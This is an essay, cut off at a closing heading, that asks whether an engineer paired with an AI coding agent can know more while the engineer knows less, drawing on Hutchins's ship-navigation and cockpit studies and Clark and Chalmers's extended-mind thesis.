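# Distributed cognition between engineers and AI agents: can the pair know more while the engineer knows less?

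## The argument and the three claims inside it

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies thinking as a process spread over people, tools and records. It now bears on a practical dispute in software engineering. Engineers hand much of their work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing, running and changing code. As a result, engineers may come to know less about the systems they build. Some argue that this loss need not matter because the knowledge belongs to the engineer and the agent together, as a *coupled system* or pair, and the pair can do more than the engineer could alone. Opponents argue either that only people know things or that relying on the pair is unsafe regardless of who or what has the knowledge.

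### From writing code to approving it

A coding agent is a language model (AI that produces text, including code) with access to files and programming tools. An engineer types a request in plain English. The agent searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the program, reads the error messages and edits again, often many times. It then gives the engineer a set of changes to accept or reject. Many other agents choose from a fixed set of operations, such as reading a balance or withdrawing money in a banking agent. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) explains that a coding agent writes and runs new scripts as it works, so nobody has listed in advance everything it might do.

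Agents need less help than they used to. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without human intervention, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

The engineer keeps the first and last stages of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI compresses the executing stage. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) describes the engineer as moving from author to "editor-of-record". Some engineers feel they do less than that. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, cites a junior engineer at a large San Francisco company who had become "basically a proxy to Claude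 Code", Anthropic's coding agent, because he just passed on his manager's instructions to it.

Much therefore depends on engineers' approval, and they do still read the code, though many don't understand every detail. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, November 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a seller of code-review software. Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before it goes into the product. But 58% said they understand the code's intent and not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

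*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* offers part of an explanation. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. But when an agent's change has already passed the automatic checks, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and nothing will reveal this.

### A log line

Suppose an engineer looks after the payment service of an online shop. She knows that card numbers must never be stored in logs, the records a program writes of its activity, because many employees can read the logs and copies of them end up in other systems. Some payments are failing, and she asks an agent to make the failures easier to diagnose. The agent adds a line that writes whole payment requests, including card numbers, to the log. All the tests pass because no test checks what the log contains. The engineer skims the change, sees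 an ordinary log line and approves it.

Between them, the engineer and the agent had all the information needed to prevent the mistake. The engineer knew the rule, and the agent had processed the file that lists what a payment request contains. If she had asked the agent whether card numbers may go into logs, it would very likely have said no. She did not ask, and the card numbers went into the logs.

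### The argument in steps

The case for not worrying about the engineer's loss runs roughly like this:

1. The unit that does the work is the pair. Neither the engineer nor the agent produces the software alone.
2. The knowledge that counts for the work is therefore the pair's knowledge, meaning whatever the two can bring to the task between them.
3. The pair's knowledge has grown. It exceeds what the engineer knew when she worked alone.
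4. So if the engineer herself comes to know less, the work has lost nothing that counts.

Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026) come close to this argument in *Skills for the future software profession*, which summarizes two roundtables of researchers and practitioners in Singapore and New York. They expect agents to carry the knowledge of software engineering, humans to carry the knowledge of the organization, and the two to combine what they know by cooperating. This covers the first two steps and adds a division of labor, but they do not take the fourth step. The article warns of *cognitive debt*, the gradual loss of developers' understanding of software that agents write or maintain, and describes how an organization can lose the knowledge it needs to modify or audit a program that still runs correctly.

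One can stop there without contradiction because the argument contains three separate claims:

- The *location claim*: the relevant knowledge belongs to the pair and not to the engineer.
- The *performance claim*: the pair can do more even though the engineer knows less.
- The *reliance claim*: it is therefore acceptable to let the engineer's knowledge decline.

The location claim is philosophical and covers the first two steps of the argument. The performance claim has to be tested by measurement. People usually substitute it for the third step because counting what a pair produces is much easier than saying what the pair knows. The reliance claim is a judgment about what to do, and it is the only one of the three that affects the shop's customers.

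The performance claim can be true even if the location claim is false. In the focus group behind *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), the dominant picture of AI was that of a subcontractor, and one theme was that a single architect with AI support can achieve what used to take a team. A homeowner who hires an electrician gets a better-wired house than he could have managed himself. We can explain this without supposing that the two jointly know how to wire a house, because the electrician knows. If an agent did the same work, someone who thinks that only persons know things would say that nobody knows how to wire the house, and that the wiring simply works. The quality of the wiring doesn't depend on which of these descriptions is right.

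Experiments also leave open whether the pair holds the understanding that the person lacks. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a website, some with a coding agent and some with a chatbot that could not edit their code. The agent helped students complete the first task but left them understanding their code less well. This is good evidence that a tool can improve a person's output while leaving them with less understanding of it. But the result is equally compatible with the missing understanding having moved into the pair and with its being nowhere. A researcher who spoke to Scientific American described the same gap between performance and learning as people "basically borrowing skills from the AI", which describes their performance but leaves open where the understanding is.

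The location claim can be true of a pair that does badly. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies distributed cognition to delusions, on the grounds that if a person and a chatbot can think together, they can also be wrong together. The paper treats cognition as more distributed the more closely the person and machine are integrated. But close integration doesn't make the pair accurate, and a false belief may be harder to dislodge when both keep confirming it.

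The reliance claim doesn't follow from the other two claims, even together. Suppose the payment engineer and her agent do hold the rule about card numbers as a pair, and that they ship twice as many fixes as she used to ship alone. The card numbers are still in the logs. Concluding that she could safely forget the rule requires assuming that the agent will be available whenever someone needs the knowledge, that the pair will apply what it knows when it matters, and that the agent won't make mistakes only she would have caught. It also requires assuming that the pair will do as well once what she learned before she had an agent has faded. Today's figures can't show this, because the pair's output still partly reflects that knowledge.

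It can also be fine for an engineer to forget something when little depends on it, whether or not the agent or the pair still knows it. *Don't Outsource the Learning*, which argues for keeping one's understanding, allows that an engineer may not need to understand boilerplate (routine code that hardly varies between projects) or a throwaway script that nobody will look at again.

### What may decline

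"The engineer knows less" can mean at least three things. She may forget facts and syntax, such as the name of a function or where a programming language requires a semicolon. She may lose skills, such as tracing a fault or reading someone else's code. Or she may not understand why a particular system behaves as it does. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) calls this understanding "project comprehension", and the computer scientist Peter Naur called it the theory of a program.

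The payment case involves facts, skill and understanding. The rule about card numbers is a fact, and an engineer who has forgotten it can relearn it from one sentence in a manual. Noticing that an ordinary-looking line breaks the rule takes skill. Suppose the shop's service replaces each card number with a harmless code, but only after the point where the agent put its log line. An engineer who knows this understands something about this particular system that no textbook contains.

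The argument from the pair seems strongest for facts and syntax, where looking something up is as good as remembering it. When Anthropic designed a test of coding mastery, it distinguished debugging, code reading, code writing and conceptual understanding. It expected low-level writing, such as remembering the syntax of functions, to matter less as AI tools spread, and considered debugging crucial for detecting when AI-generated code is wrong. These categories mostly describe abilities that engineers carry from job to job, whereas understanding of a particular system doesn't carry over. *Rasoi* (2026) divides that understanding into knowledge of the implementation, such as how data moves through the code, and knowledge of the architecture, meaning the system's major parts. An engineer who works with agents might lose knowledge of the implementation but keep knowledge of the architecture.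 We can therefore infer little about whether engineers still understand their systems from evidence that they are forgetting syntax, or vice versa.

Engineers can also lack understanding in more than one way. *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) describes engineers who delegate before they understand a system, and so never come to understand it, and engineers whose understanding was accurate for an earlier version of the system but goes out of date as generated changes alter it. Seniority does not decide which of these happens, since someone with twenty years in the profession who joined the project last month does not understand it yet either. Ginac illustrates outdated understanding with an invented case, also about payments. An engineer built the logic that retries failed payments, and for six months she has approved generated changes to it, all of which passed their tests. When customers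 start seeing duplicate charges, she goes straight to the check she designed to stop duplicates and finds it working perfectly. The duplicates occur because one of the generated changes gave every retry a new identifying key, so her check treats each retry as a new payment.

Ginac distinguishes both conditions from inattention, where a person has the understanding but fails to use it. A person who finds the fault when prompted to check was inattentive, while one who still misses it lacked a current understanding of the code. By this test, the engineer who approved the log line was inattentive, because she would see the problem within seconds if asked to reread it. She has not forgotten anything, so her case alone is no evidence that working with agents makes engineers know less. But if she had joined last month and never learned what a payment request contains, or if she remembered a time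 when requests carried only the harmless code, the line would still look fine to her after two careful readings with the rule in mind.

### Writing, calculators, compilers

Both sides appeal to history. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* points out that people used writing, notebooks and calculators to remember and calculate long before generative AI. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) goes further and argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and other things. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) draws on classic accounts of such tools to argue that people who relied on them often reorganized and specialized their mental work rather than simply getting worse at thinking.

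The nearest precedent for programmers is the compiler, which translates code people can read into instructions a processor can execute. Most programmers no longer write those instructions themselves, and hardly anyone inspects the ones a compiler produces. *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* treats agents as a further layer of abstraction and calls abstraction "a license to forget". Nobody can hold an app, the operating system and the physics of the chip in mind at once, so a programmer who wants to understand anything has to forget most of what lies beneath it. This is probably the best argument that forgetting can be harmless, and it does not depend on the location claim. The essay concedes that agents are not compilers yet, because someone has to catch their mistakes, but it holds that for some classes of app people can already keep the specification and regenerate the code.

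Satellite navigation is a less comforting precedent. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that it has eroded people's ability to find their own way, and he considers generative AI the first technology to automate thinking and interpretation. *AI as Part of Self* raises some of the same concerns, despite its reassuring reading of the past. An AI system may combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single step, which gives the user fewer chances to judge how far to trust the result.

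The precedents leave open whether an agent replaces a step in the reasoning or the reasoning itself. A calculator divides, but the person using it still has to see that the problem calls for division. A compiler translates decisions that the programmer has already made. In the payment service, the engineer asked only for failures that were easier to diagnose, and the agent chose what to log. If she had asked for a line that records the payment's reference number and the error code, she would have made that decision herself, and the agent would have acted much more like a compiler. So the answer may differ from one request to the next, even for the same engineer and agent.

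## The case from distributed cognition: ships, cockpits and programming teams

The idea that a group can work out things none of its members could alone is older than AI agents, and its best-known evidence comes from ships. In the 1980s Edwin Hutchins, then a civilian scientist at a US Navy laboratory, went to sea to study how individual navigators think. After his first stretch aboard, he decided he also had to study what went on between them. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) treats the navigation team, its instruments and its charts as one system that computes the ship's position. This kind of analysis follows each piece of information from one person or instrument to the next. It depends little on whether a chart could be part of somebody's mind, as the extended-mind thesis allows.

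### How a navy team finds its position

For most of a voyage one person does the navigating, as Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, explain. Near land the calculations may become too much for anyone alone, and a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how a team of up to ten did this on a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the *Palau*, usually once every three minutes, as the ship moved through San Diego harbor. The core of the cycle runs like this:

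1. The plotter, who works at the chart, chooses three landmarks that the crew can see from the ship and find on the chart, such as a tower or the end of a pier.
2. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight the landmarks through an alidade, a telescopic sight whose scale takes its directions from the gyrocompass (an electrically driven compass that points to true north). At a signal they read off each landmark's *bearing*, its direction in degrees clockwise from north, and report it by telephone.
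3. A recorder on the bridge writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a straightedge combined with a protractor, and draws a line at that angle through the landmark on the chart. The ship must be somewhere on the line.
5. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, which gives the ship's position. The plotter projects where the ship will be next and chooses landmarks for the following round.

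Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team occasionally compares its visual sightings with radar and other sources.

Finding a ship's position from bearings is a trigonometry problem, but nobody on the bridge does any trigonometry. The alidade gives the bearing of a tower on the shore as a number, the hoey turns that number back into an angle, and the chart, which contains the results of many earlier surveys, turns the angles into a position. In Hutchins's view, such instruments replace a hard task with one that people find easy, such as lining up an edge with a mark, rather than amplifying anyone's abilities. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, gives another example, the three-minute rule. The number of yards a ship covers in three minutes, divided by 100, is roughly its speed in knots, so a navigator who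 measures at that interval needs no algebra.

Giere, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, points out that no one person could perform all these tasks in the time available. The sailors at the alidades needn't know what their numbers are for, and the plotter depends on sightings that others took. Magnus (2007), in *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*, argues that the hoey and the rulers do some of the computing, so what happens in the plotter's mind isn't enough to reconstruct the process. This is a reply to the possible objection that the plotter finds the position and uses everyone else as an instrument.

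The shortage of time proves little by itself. One person can't carry a piano downstairs either, and we can explain how four people manage it by adding up their strength. A better reason to study the group is that the same people may do well or badly depending on how they are organized. Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks and found that more communication between the members was not always better. We therefore can't predict how well a group will do by testing each member separately. An engineer and an agent might do better or worse together than we would expect from their separate records.

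Giere also distinguishes this kind of organized work from pooling, where people just combine what each of them knows. The navigation team gathers and combines its information on a schedule, and passes each item to the person who needs it next. The payment engineer and her agent together knew enough to prevent their mistake, but had no procedure for combining what they knew before the change went through.

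### The speeds in the cockpit

Hutchins's study of airline cockpits comes even closer to the argument from the pair, because it describes people who have to remember less while the flight goes just as well. An airliner slowing to land has to change the shape of its wings by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each wing shape has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. Below that speed, the plane comes too close to a stall, an abrupt loss of lift.

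In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how the pilots of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, keep track of their landing speeds. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds. The pilot opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds, which lists the speeds for that weight, and props it up where both pilots can see it. Each pilot then slides four markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of an airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. Later, as the plane slows and the needle nears the first bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the slats, and neither pilot has to recall the number 227.

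Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call speed bugs memory aids, as people usually do. Pilots with speed bugs don't remember speeds any better than pilots without them. Instead, they judge whether a needle is close to a marker. He writes that "individual pilot memory has not been enhanced" and attributes the memory to the cockpit as a whole. A speed marked on a dial is also much less likely to be lost than one a busy pilot has to remember.

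The pilots have given up little, though. They can look up the speeds for today's weight, but they still have to know what each bug means, and so which wing shape belongs to which part of the dial, because the dial doesn't show it. The speeds are also in several places at once: on the card, on both dials, in what the pilots say to each other and to some extent in their memories. Hutchins calls the system "surprisingly redundant". Before landing, each pilot compares the two dials with each other and with the card.

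Hutchins's account draws on an airline's operations manual and on more than 100 flights as an observer, but he presents a stylized version of the procedure and no extended observations. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, a later reply, finds that his analysis improves on studies of individual pilots but falls short of describing how crew and cockpit work as one system. Hutchins shows convincingly how a cockpit can store what pilots would otherwise have to remember, but he doesn't measure how often this arrangement fails.

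### Two programmers, one change

In 1991 Nick Flor and Hutchins applied the same approach to software, analyzing two programmers as they worked together to change an existing program. Sharp and Robinson call this the most widely cited use of distributed cognition in the study of software development, and they list seven properties that Flor and Hutchins found in the pair. One is that two programmers search through more possible solutions than one would, because they bring different experience. Another is a shared memory for old plans. If one partner has forgotten an idea they set aside earlier, the other can bring it back. The partners can also work out together a step that neither has stated clearly.

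Flor and Hutchins's study is the closest precedent for the engineer and her agent, and an agent can plausibly provide some of these benefits. It can propose five designs in a minute and search a record of the ones she rejected. But Flor and Hutchins observed a single episode, and both of their subjects were programmers, so each could point out the other's bad plans. If only one partner can follow the code, the pair may still generate plenty of alternatives, but it is less able to choose between them.

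The ship, the cockpit and the programmers are good evidence that a system can have cognitive properties its members lack. The navigation team computes positions that no sailor computes alone, and the cockpit keeps track of speeds that neither pilot has to memorize. This supports the first step of the argument from the pair, that the pair is the unit that does the work. Saying that such a system *knows* anything is a further step, which Giere declines to take even though he accepts Hutchins's analysis.

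### How the team catches its own errors

The same research helps explain why these systems are reliable. Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams detected and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves, so the high error rates weren't apparent from the final positions alone.

Seifert and Hutchins identify four things that a person needs in order to detect an error:

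- access to the mistake, or to some sign of it
- knowledge of how the job should go, or what the result should look like
- attention to it at the right time
- a perspective from which this kind of mistake stands out.

What the engineer who approved the log line lacked was attention.

On the ships, much of the knowledge comes from how careers progress. Novices start by taking readings and later move on to processing them. Readings pass through the team in the same order, so a person who receives a wrong number has usually once done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins did not think anyone had designed the system this way, but it makes errors much easier to diagnose.

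They describe a novice whose ship was already some way west of a harbor at noon. When asked how much farther west it could go and still be back by 16:00, he marked off four hours' sailing from the harbor entrance, to a point far out at sea. A more experienced sailor saw immediately that the ship would have to turn back before reaching that point to return in time. The novice seemed to have started from a more familiar problem about distance. An expert who recognizes this can explain the mistake as well as correct it.

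The procedure itself exposes some errors. Two lines would be enough to give a position, but the team always draws three, and if one bearing is wrong, the triangle they form gets bigger. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches how the others do the calculations but does none of them. This sounds a lot like the job many people now expect engineers to do with agents, except that the Navy gives it to someone who could do the calculations.

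In one respect, this evidence supports letting one member's knowledge shrink. The sailors at the alidades can know very little about navigation, and the ship still gets into harbor. But their ignorance is meant to be temporary, since they are learning the jobs ahead of them, and people further along the chain can make up for it because they know the sailors' jobs. An engineer who supervises an agent is in the position of the plotter or the evaluator, whose knowledge the team depends on to catch everyone else's mistakes.

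The agent could supply the overlap in knowledge instead of the engineer. If it knows most of what she knows, it seems able to catch her errors, which is a real advantage of working with an agent. But this leaves open who would catch the agent's errors.

Seifert and Hutchins list the cost of training several people in the same skills as one disadvantage of overlap, and they knew of no way to quantify the tradeoff. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* reports that researchers who study high-reliability organizations also regard functional overlap as an important source of reliability. This work doesn't establish how much an engineer needs to know, but it does count against assuming that she can safely forget whatever the agent knows.

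### When the gyrocompass failed

While a ship was entering harbor, an engineering breakdown disabled its gyrocompass, and Hutchins watched how the navigation team responded. Navy crews prepare for such failures. *Gyrocompass Error*, a Navy training text, warns that one power failure can make the whole gyrocompass system useless and names the magnetic compass, which needs no electricity, as the fallback.

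Falling back on the magnetic compass requires a lot of arithmetic. Without the gyrocompass, an alidade can show a landmark's angle from the ship's bow but not its direction from north. Someone has to add the ship's heading from the magnetic compass, corrected for deviation and variation. Deviation is the effect of the ship's own metal and equipment on the needle, and variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north. If the compass reads 40°, the deviation is 2° east, the variation is 14° east and the landmark is 70° to the right of the bow, the landmark's true bearing is 40 + 2 + 14 + 70 = 126°.

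That is three additions for each landmark and nine for each round. If one person works out the true heading (40 + 2 + 14 = 56°) and another adds the three angles to it, five additions are enough, as long as the ship holds its course. Mistakes are also easy to make. An article on the newly developed gyrocompass (U.S. Naval Institute, 1911) noted that navigators always had opportunities to apply a correction in the wrong direction.

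Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the team searched rather chaotically, trying different ways to do the calculations and share them out, before it settled into a new stable arrangement. In hindsight the result looked like a good designer's plan. Some of it came from deliberate thought, but the division of labor emerged because each person adapted to what seemed to be needed at his own post. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did.

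This is probably the most striking evidence in this work for treating the system as the unit of analysis. The team solved a problem about its own organization, and for a while nobody on the bridge could have described the solution. It is only one incident on one ship, but that is enough to show that this can happen.

It gives much less support to the idea that members can safely know less. The sailors could pass the additions back and forth because they could do additions, and somebody had to know that a magnetic heading needs correcting. If each of them had known only how to read a working gyrocompass, they would have had nothing to reorganize. What they knew beyond their normal duties was of little use on an ordinary day, and it was what they had to work with when the equipment failed. (Pilots face a similar problem when an autopilot disconnects and they have to take over.)

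Ships have since automated much of this work. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, off Massachusetts, after the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose. The equipment had switched to estimating the ship's position, and for more than a day the officers didn't notice that the estimate was drifting from the true position. *On Your Watch* uses the grounding to argue that automation changes people's work instead of simply taking over part of it, introducing new ways to go wrong and delaying the chance to notice them. The *Palau*'s team made many errors but had a new chance to catch them every three minutes.

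### An engineer and an agent in place of the team

An engineer and an agent are easy to describe in Hutchins's terms. Her request, the code, the test results and the agent's summary are all representations that one of them produces and the other uses. They also divide the steps between them. It is harder to tell whether the pair also has the features that made the navigation team reliable.

The agent and the engineer don't share a career. An experienced engineer has written code herself, so for now she may stand to the agent much as the plotter stands to the sailors. But someone who enters the profession today may never do the agent's part of the job. If agents come to hold the engineering knowledge and humans the organizational knowledge, as Roychoudhury and colleagues forecast, this would become permanent, and engineers would be like plotters who have never used an alidade. Roychoudhury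 and colleagues also point out that a developer may successfully integrate generated code without knowing which business rules must always hold.

This may understate how much the two have in common. An agent has learned from an enormous amount of text by programmers, and its general knowledge probably overlaps with an engineer's more than a novice sailor's does with a navigator's. They are less likely to share experience of this particular service, such as the outage two years ago that explains an odd-looking check. In the payment case they did share the relevant rule, but shared knowledge lets one partner catch the other's error only if that partner checks the work.

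Engineers and AI agents have a harder time observing each other than sailors do. People on a ship's bridge can see and hear much of what the others are doing, and Seifert and Hutchins found that team members caught many errors by monitoring the people around them. An agent may make dozens of edits while the engineer is in a meeting, and it has no information about the meeting unless somebody provides it. Roychoudhury and colleagues expect future projects to store prompts and records of what agents did alongside the code. Engineers could then see much more of the work, though they would still have to find the time to read it.

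Evidence suggests that many developers don't look very closely. *Programming by Chat* (2026) analyzed 11,579 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant in their code editors. When something failed, the developers rarely said what in the code might be causing it. They often wrote just "still not working" and left the diagnosis to the assistant. These developers are closer to the sailors at the alidades, who report a reading and leave someone else to interpret it. But they are also the final judges of the result, a job the Navy gives to its most experienced people.

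The last difference is in the procedure. The fix cycle has the same steps every time, including the third line as a check, so everyone knows what should come next and can tell when something is missing. A coding agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones next time. Automated tests are the closest equivalent to the third line, but if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, they may share a mistake, as two bearings would if taken with the same badly adjusted sight.

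Some researchers would say that such a pair is the wrong way to apply Hutchins. *Channels and Substrates* (2026) objects to the usual practice of inserting AI into people's work as an independent agent and proposes building it into the instruments and surroundings people already use. Such a tool would be more like a speed bug than a crew member. It might highlight every place where card numbers enter the payment code and leave the engineer to write the log line.

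### Which task?

Magnus counts an activity as distributed cognition if it meets two conditions. The task must be one that would count as cognition if a single person did it entirely in their head, and the process that carries it out must extend beyond one person's body. Multiplying 372 by 821 with pencil and paper qualifies. This standard is quite low, which affects how we read all of these cases. An engineer working with a terrible agent meets it as easily as one working with an excellent agent, so calling the pair a distributed cognitive system doesn't mean that it works well.

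It also follows that a system counts as distributed cognition only relative to some task. Magnus illustrates this with a double-blind drug trial, in which neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real drug. The trial is distributed cognition if its task is to find out whether the drug works, because one mind could in principle discover that. The same people, vials and procedures are not distributed cognition if the task is to carry out a double-blind trial, because a single mind can't keep that kind of secret from itself. Since we judge a system by how well it performs its task, people who disagree about the task may also disagree about whether the system is doing well.

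The argument from the pair depends heavily on this choice. If the task is to work out a change that makes failed payments easier to diagnose and passes the tests, the log line was a success, and it wouldn't matter if the engineer had forgotten everything she knew about card numbers. But if the task is to work out, whenever something changes over the next ten years, whether the service still keeps customers' card numbers safe, the same log line is a failure. The engineer's understanding is then also part of the process, because she may be the only one who remembers why a check is there after the company has switched to another agent. Studies that count finished changes are, in effect, measuring performance on the first task.

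But the choice isn't arbitrary. Magnus argues against treating the double-blind procedure as the point of a drug trial, since we value it only because it makes the results more reliable. Similarly, an online shop wants changes to its payment service because it wants the service to work. The longer task is therefore the better description in that case, though the shorter one is adequate for a script that someone will run once and delete.

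Work that has to continue for years includes preparing the people who will do it next. Seifert and Hutchins say that a system of cooperative work has to produce its result and reproduce itself at the same time, because experienced members leave and less experienced ones replace them. The Navy lets novices take real bearings on real ships and accepts some extra errors so that it will have plotters later. If a company hands all its junior engineers' work to agents, it may ship more code this year, but it will have to find its future evaluators somewhere else.

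## The case from the extended mind, and whether an agent meets its conditions

The extended-mind thesis goes further than Hutchins's work by claiming that, under certain conditions, an outside resource is part of an individual's mind. If a coding agent met those conditions, an engineer who relies on it would have lost less knowledge than she seems to have, because some of the knowledge no longer in her brain would still be in her mind.

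### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, discuss Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's turning of shapes is part of the player's thinking, it is hard to say why the button's is not. The button is outside the skull, but the dispute is about whether that matters. The rule behind this argument has become known as the *parity principle*. It states that if part of the world does a job we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking.

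Clark and Chalmers follow the Tetris argument, which is about processes, with a similar one about beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

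One could object that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything he does. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

Four features of the notebook make them confident about Otto:

- He uses it constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
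- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They consider the fourth feature open to argument, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. The first three, they think, certainly matter.

### Whose knowledge would it be?

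*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes the extended-mind thesis as differing from distributed cognition in level, because the thesis is about when a resource belongs to one individual's cognitive system. On the *Palau*, the team found the ship's position, and it would be strange to say that the plotter's mind included the sailors. In the museum case, the belief is Otto's and not the notebook's.

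This changes the argument about engineers. Take the version of the payment case in which the engineer joined last month and never learned what a payment request contains. According to the location claim, she doesn't know that it contains card numbers, but the pair does. If the agent is to her what the notebook is to Otto, then she believes it herself, although the thought has never crossed her mind. That would suit the argument from the pair even better, because there would be no loss to excuse. (Clark and Chalmers argue only about belief, and knowledge may require more, such as deserving credit for being right.)

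But it also shows that a belief of this kind may have little effect. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's entry as a belief because it guides what he does. The newcomer approves the log line anyway, so the information about card numbers didn't guide her decision. People sometimes fail to act on what they believe, so one lapse wouldn't settle whether this counts as a belief. But if the information regularly stays in the agent unless she thinks of the right question, it doesn't guide her actions the way Otto's notebook guides his.

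### Will it be there when she needs it?

Clark and Chalmers anticipate the worry that outside resources aren't always available. One of their examples is the stereotypical engineer of earlier decades, who always carried a slide rule. They think occasional gaps don't matter if a resource is generally there when he needs it, because sleep and alcohol interrupt the brain's abilities too.

A coding agent does well by this standard on an ordinary working day. An engineer can ask it a question in plain English and get an answer in seconds, which may be faster than Otto can find the right page. But the standard concerns the times when the information would be useful, so an agent that is available 99% of the time may still fall short if it is unavailable on the night the payment service goes down.

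Access can also end for good if an employer cancels the subscription or the provider retires the model. Clark and Chalmers consider a similar case, in which someone takes Otto's notebook away, and reply that a surgeon could likewise tamper with Inga's brain. The possibility that Otto will lose his notebook doesn't stop him from believing what is in it now.

That is a fair answer to a question about what Otto believes today. But the reliance claim is about what the engineer will be able to do in the coming years, and the thesis offers no reassurance about that. Clark and Chalmers say that removing the outside component would reduce what the person can do, just as removing part of the brain would. They also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If the agent is part of the engineer's mind, she has more reason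 to care who can switch it off.

Memory is another difficulty. Otto's notebook keeps what he writes in it, but a coding agent starts each session with no memory of the last one unless someone has arranged for it to keep notes. The engineer may explain on Monday why an odd-looking check must stay in the code, and find on Thursday that the agent proposes to delete it.

Keeping notes helps, but a search can miss information that has been stored. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe a chatbot they built called Digital Andy. It searches 58 of Clark's publications for passages that resemble the user's question, then passes them to a language model along with the question. They divided the publications in two ways, into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections. When they asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the search through paragraphs found the right passage, but the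 search through sections did not, although the text was the same. In a longer section, a brief mention of a cat has little effect on the numbers that the search uses to compare meanings. A search could miss a sentence about card numbers in a long design document for the same reason.

### Has she endorsed it?

Clark later stated the trust condition more strictly. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa quote him as requiring that a person trust what the resource provides about as much as a clear memory. The person should not usually subject it to critical scrutiny, "unlike the opinions of other people, for example".

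Many engineers don't treat their agents this way. In the survey that Kerner reported, most respondents said that developers still review AI-generated code by hand, whereas people don't normally check their memory of an address before walking there. The minority who mostly just check that the code works are closer to Otto. Engineers who review less carefully are therefore more likely to meet this condition.

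The agent does worse still on past endorsement. Otto wrote 53rd Street in his notebook because he had accepted that the museum is there. When an agent writes a new function or answers a new question, the engineer has not accepted anything yet. We could drop this condition, as Clark and Chalmers allow, but then an engineer who trusted her agent enough might already believe whatever it would tell her about thousands of files she has never opened. Clark and Chalmers ask whether they believe the contents of a page before reading it, but give no general answer. They say the internet is likely to fail several of the conditions unless the person is unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

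Code that she approved last month is a better candidate, since she did endorse it in some sense. But engineers often approve code without understanding every detail. The payment engineer endorsed a change that would make failures easier to diagnose, but not the idea that card numbers may go into the log, even though the line she approved put them there.

Replacing the model makes matters worse. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe the new entries if somebody tampered with his notebook. An engineer whose provider switches her to a new model is in a similar position. The new model may be better in almost every way, but she has no history with it, and it may answer some of her old questions differently.

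The closest thing to Otto's notebook may therefore be a file of project notes that the engineer wrote herself and that the agent reads at the start of each session. She has endorsed its contents and can open it without the agent. As Smart and colleagues point out, different models can also use the same external store without any change to the store. The extended-mind thesis may well apply to such a file. But the file contains only what somebody thought to write down, and engineers kept notes long before they had agents. The file can't support the claim that everything the agent can work out is already part of her mind.

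### A notebook that acts

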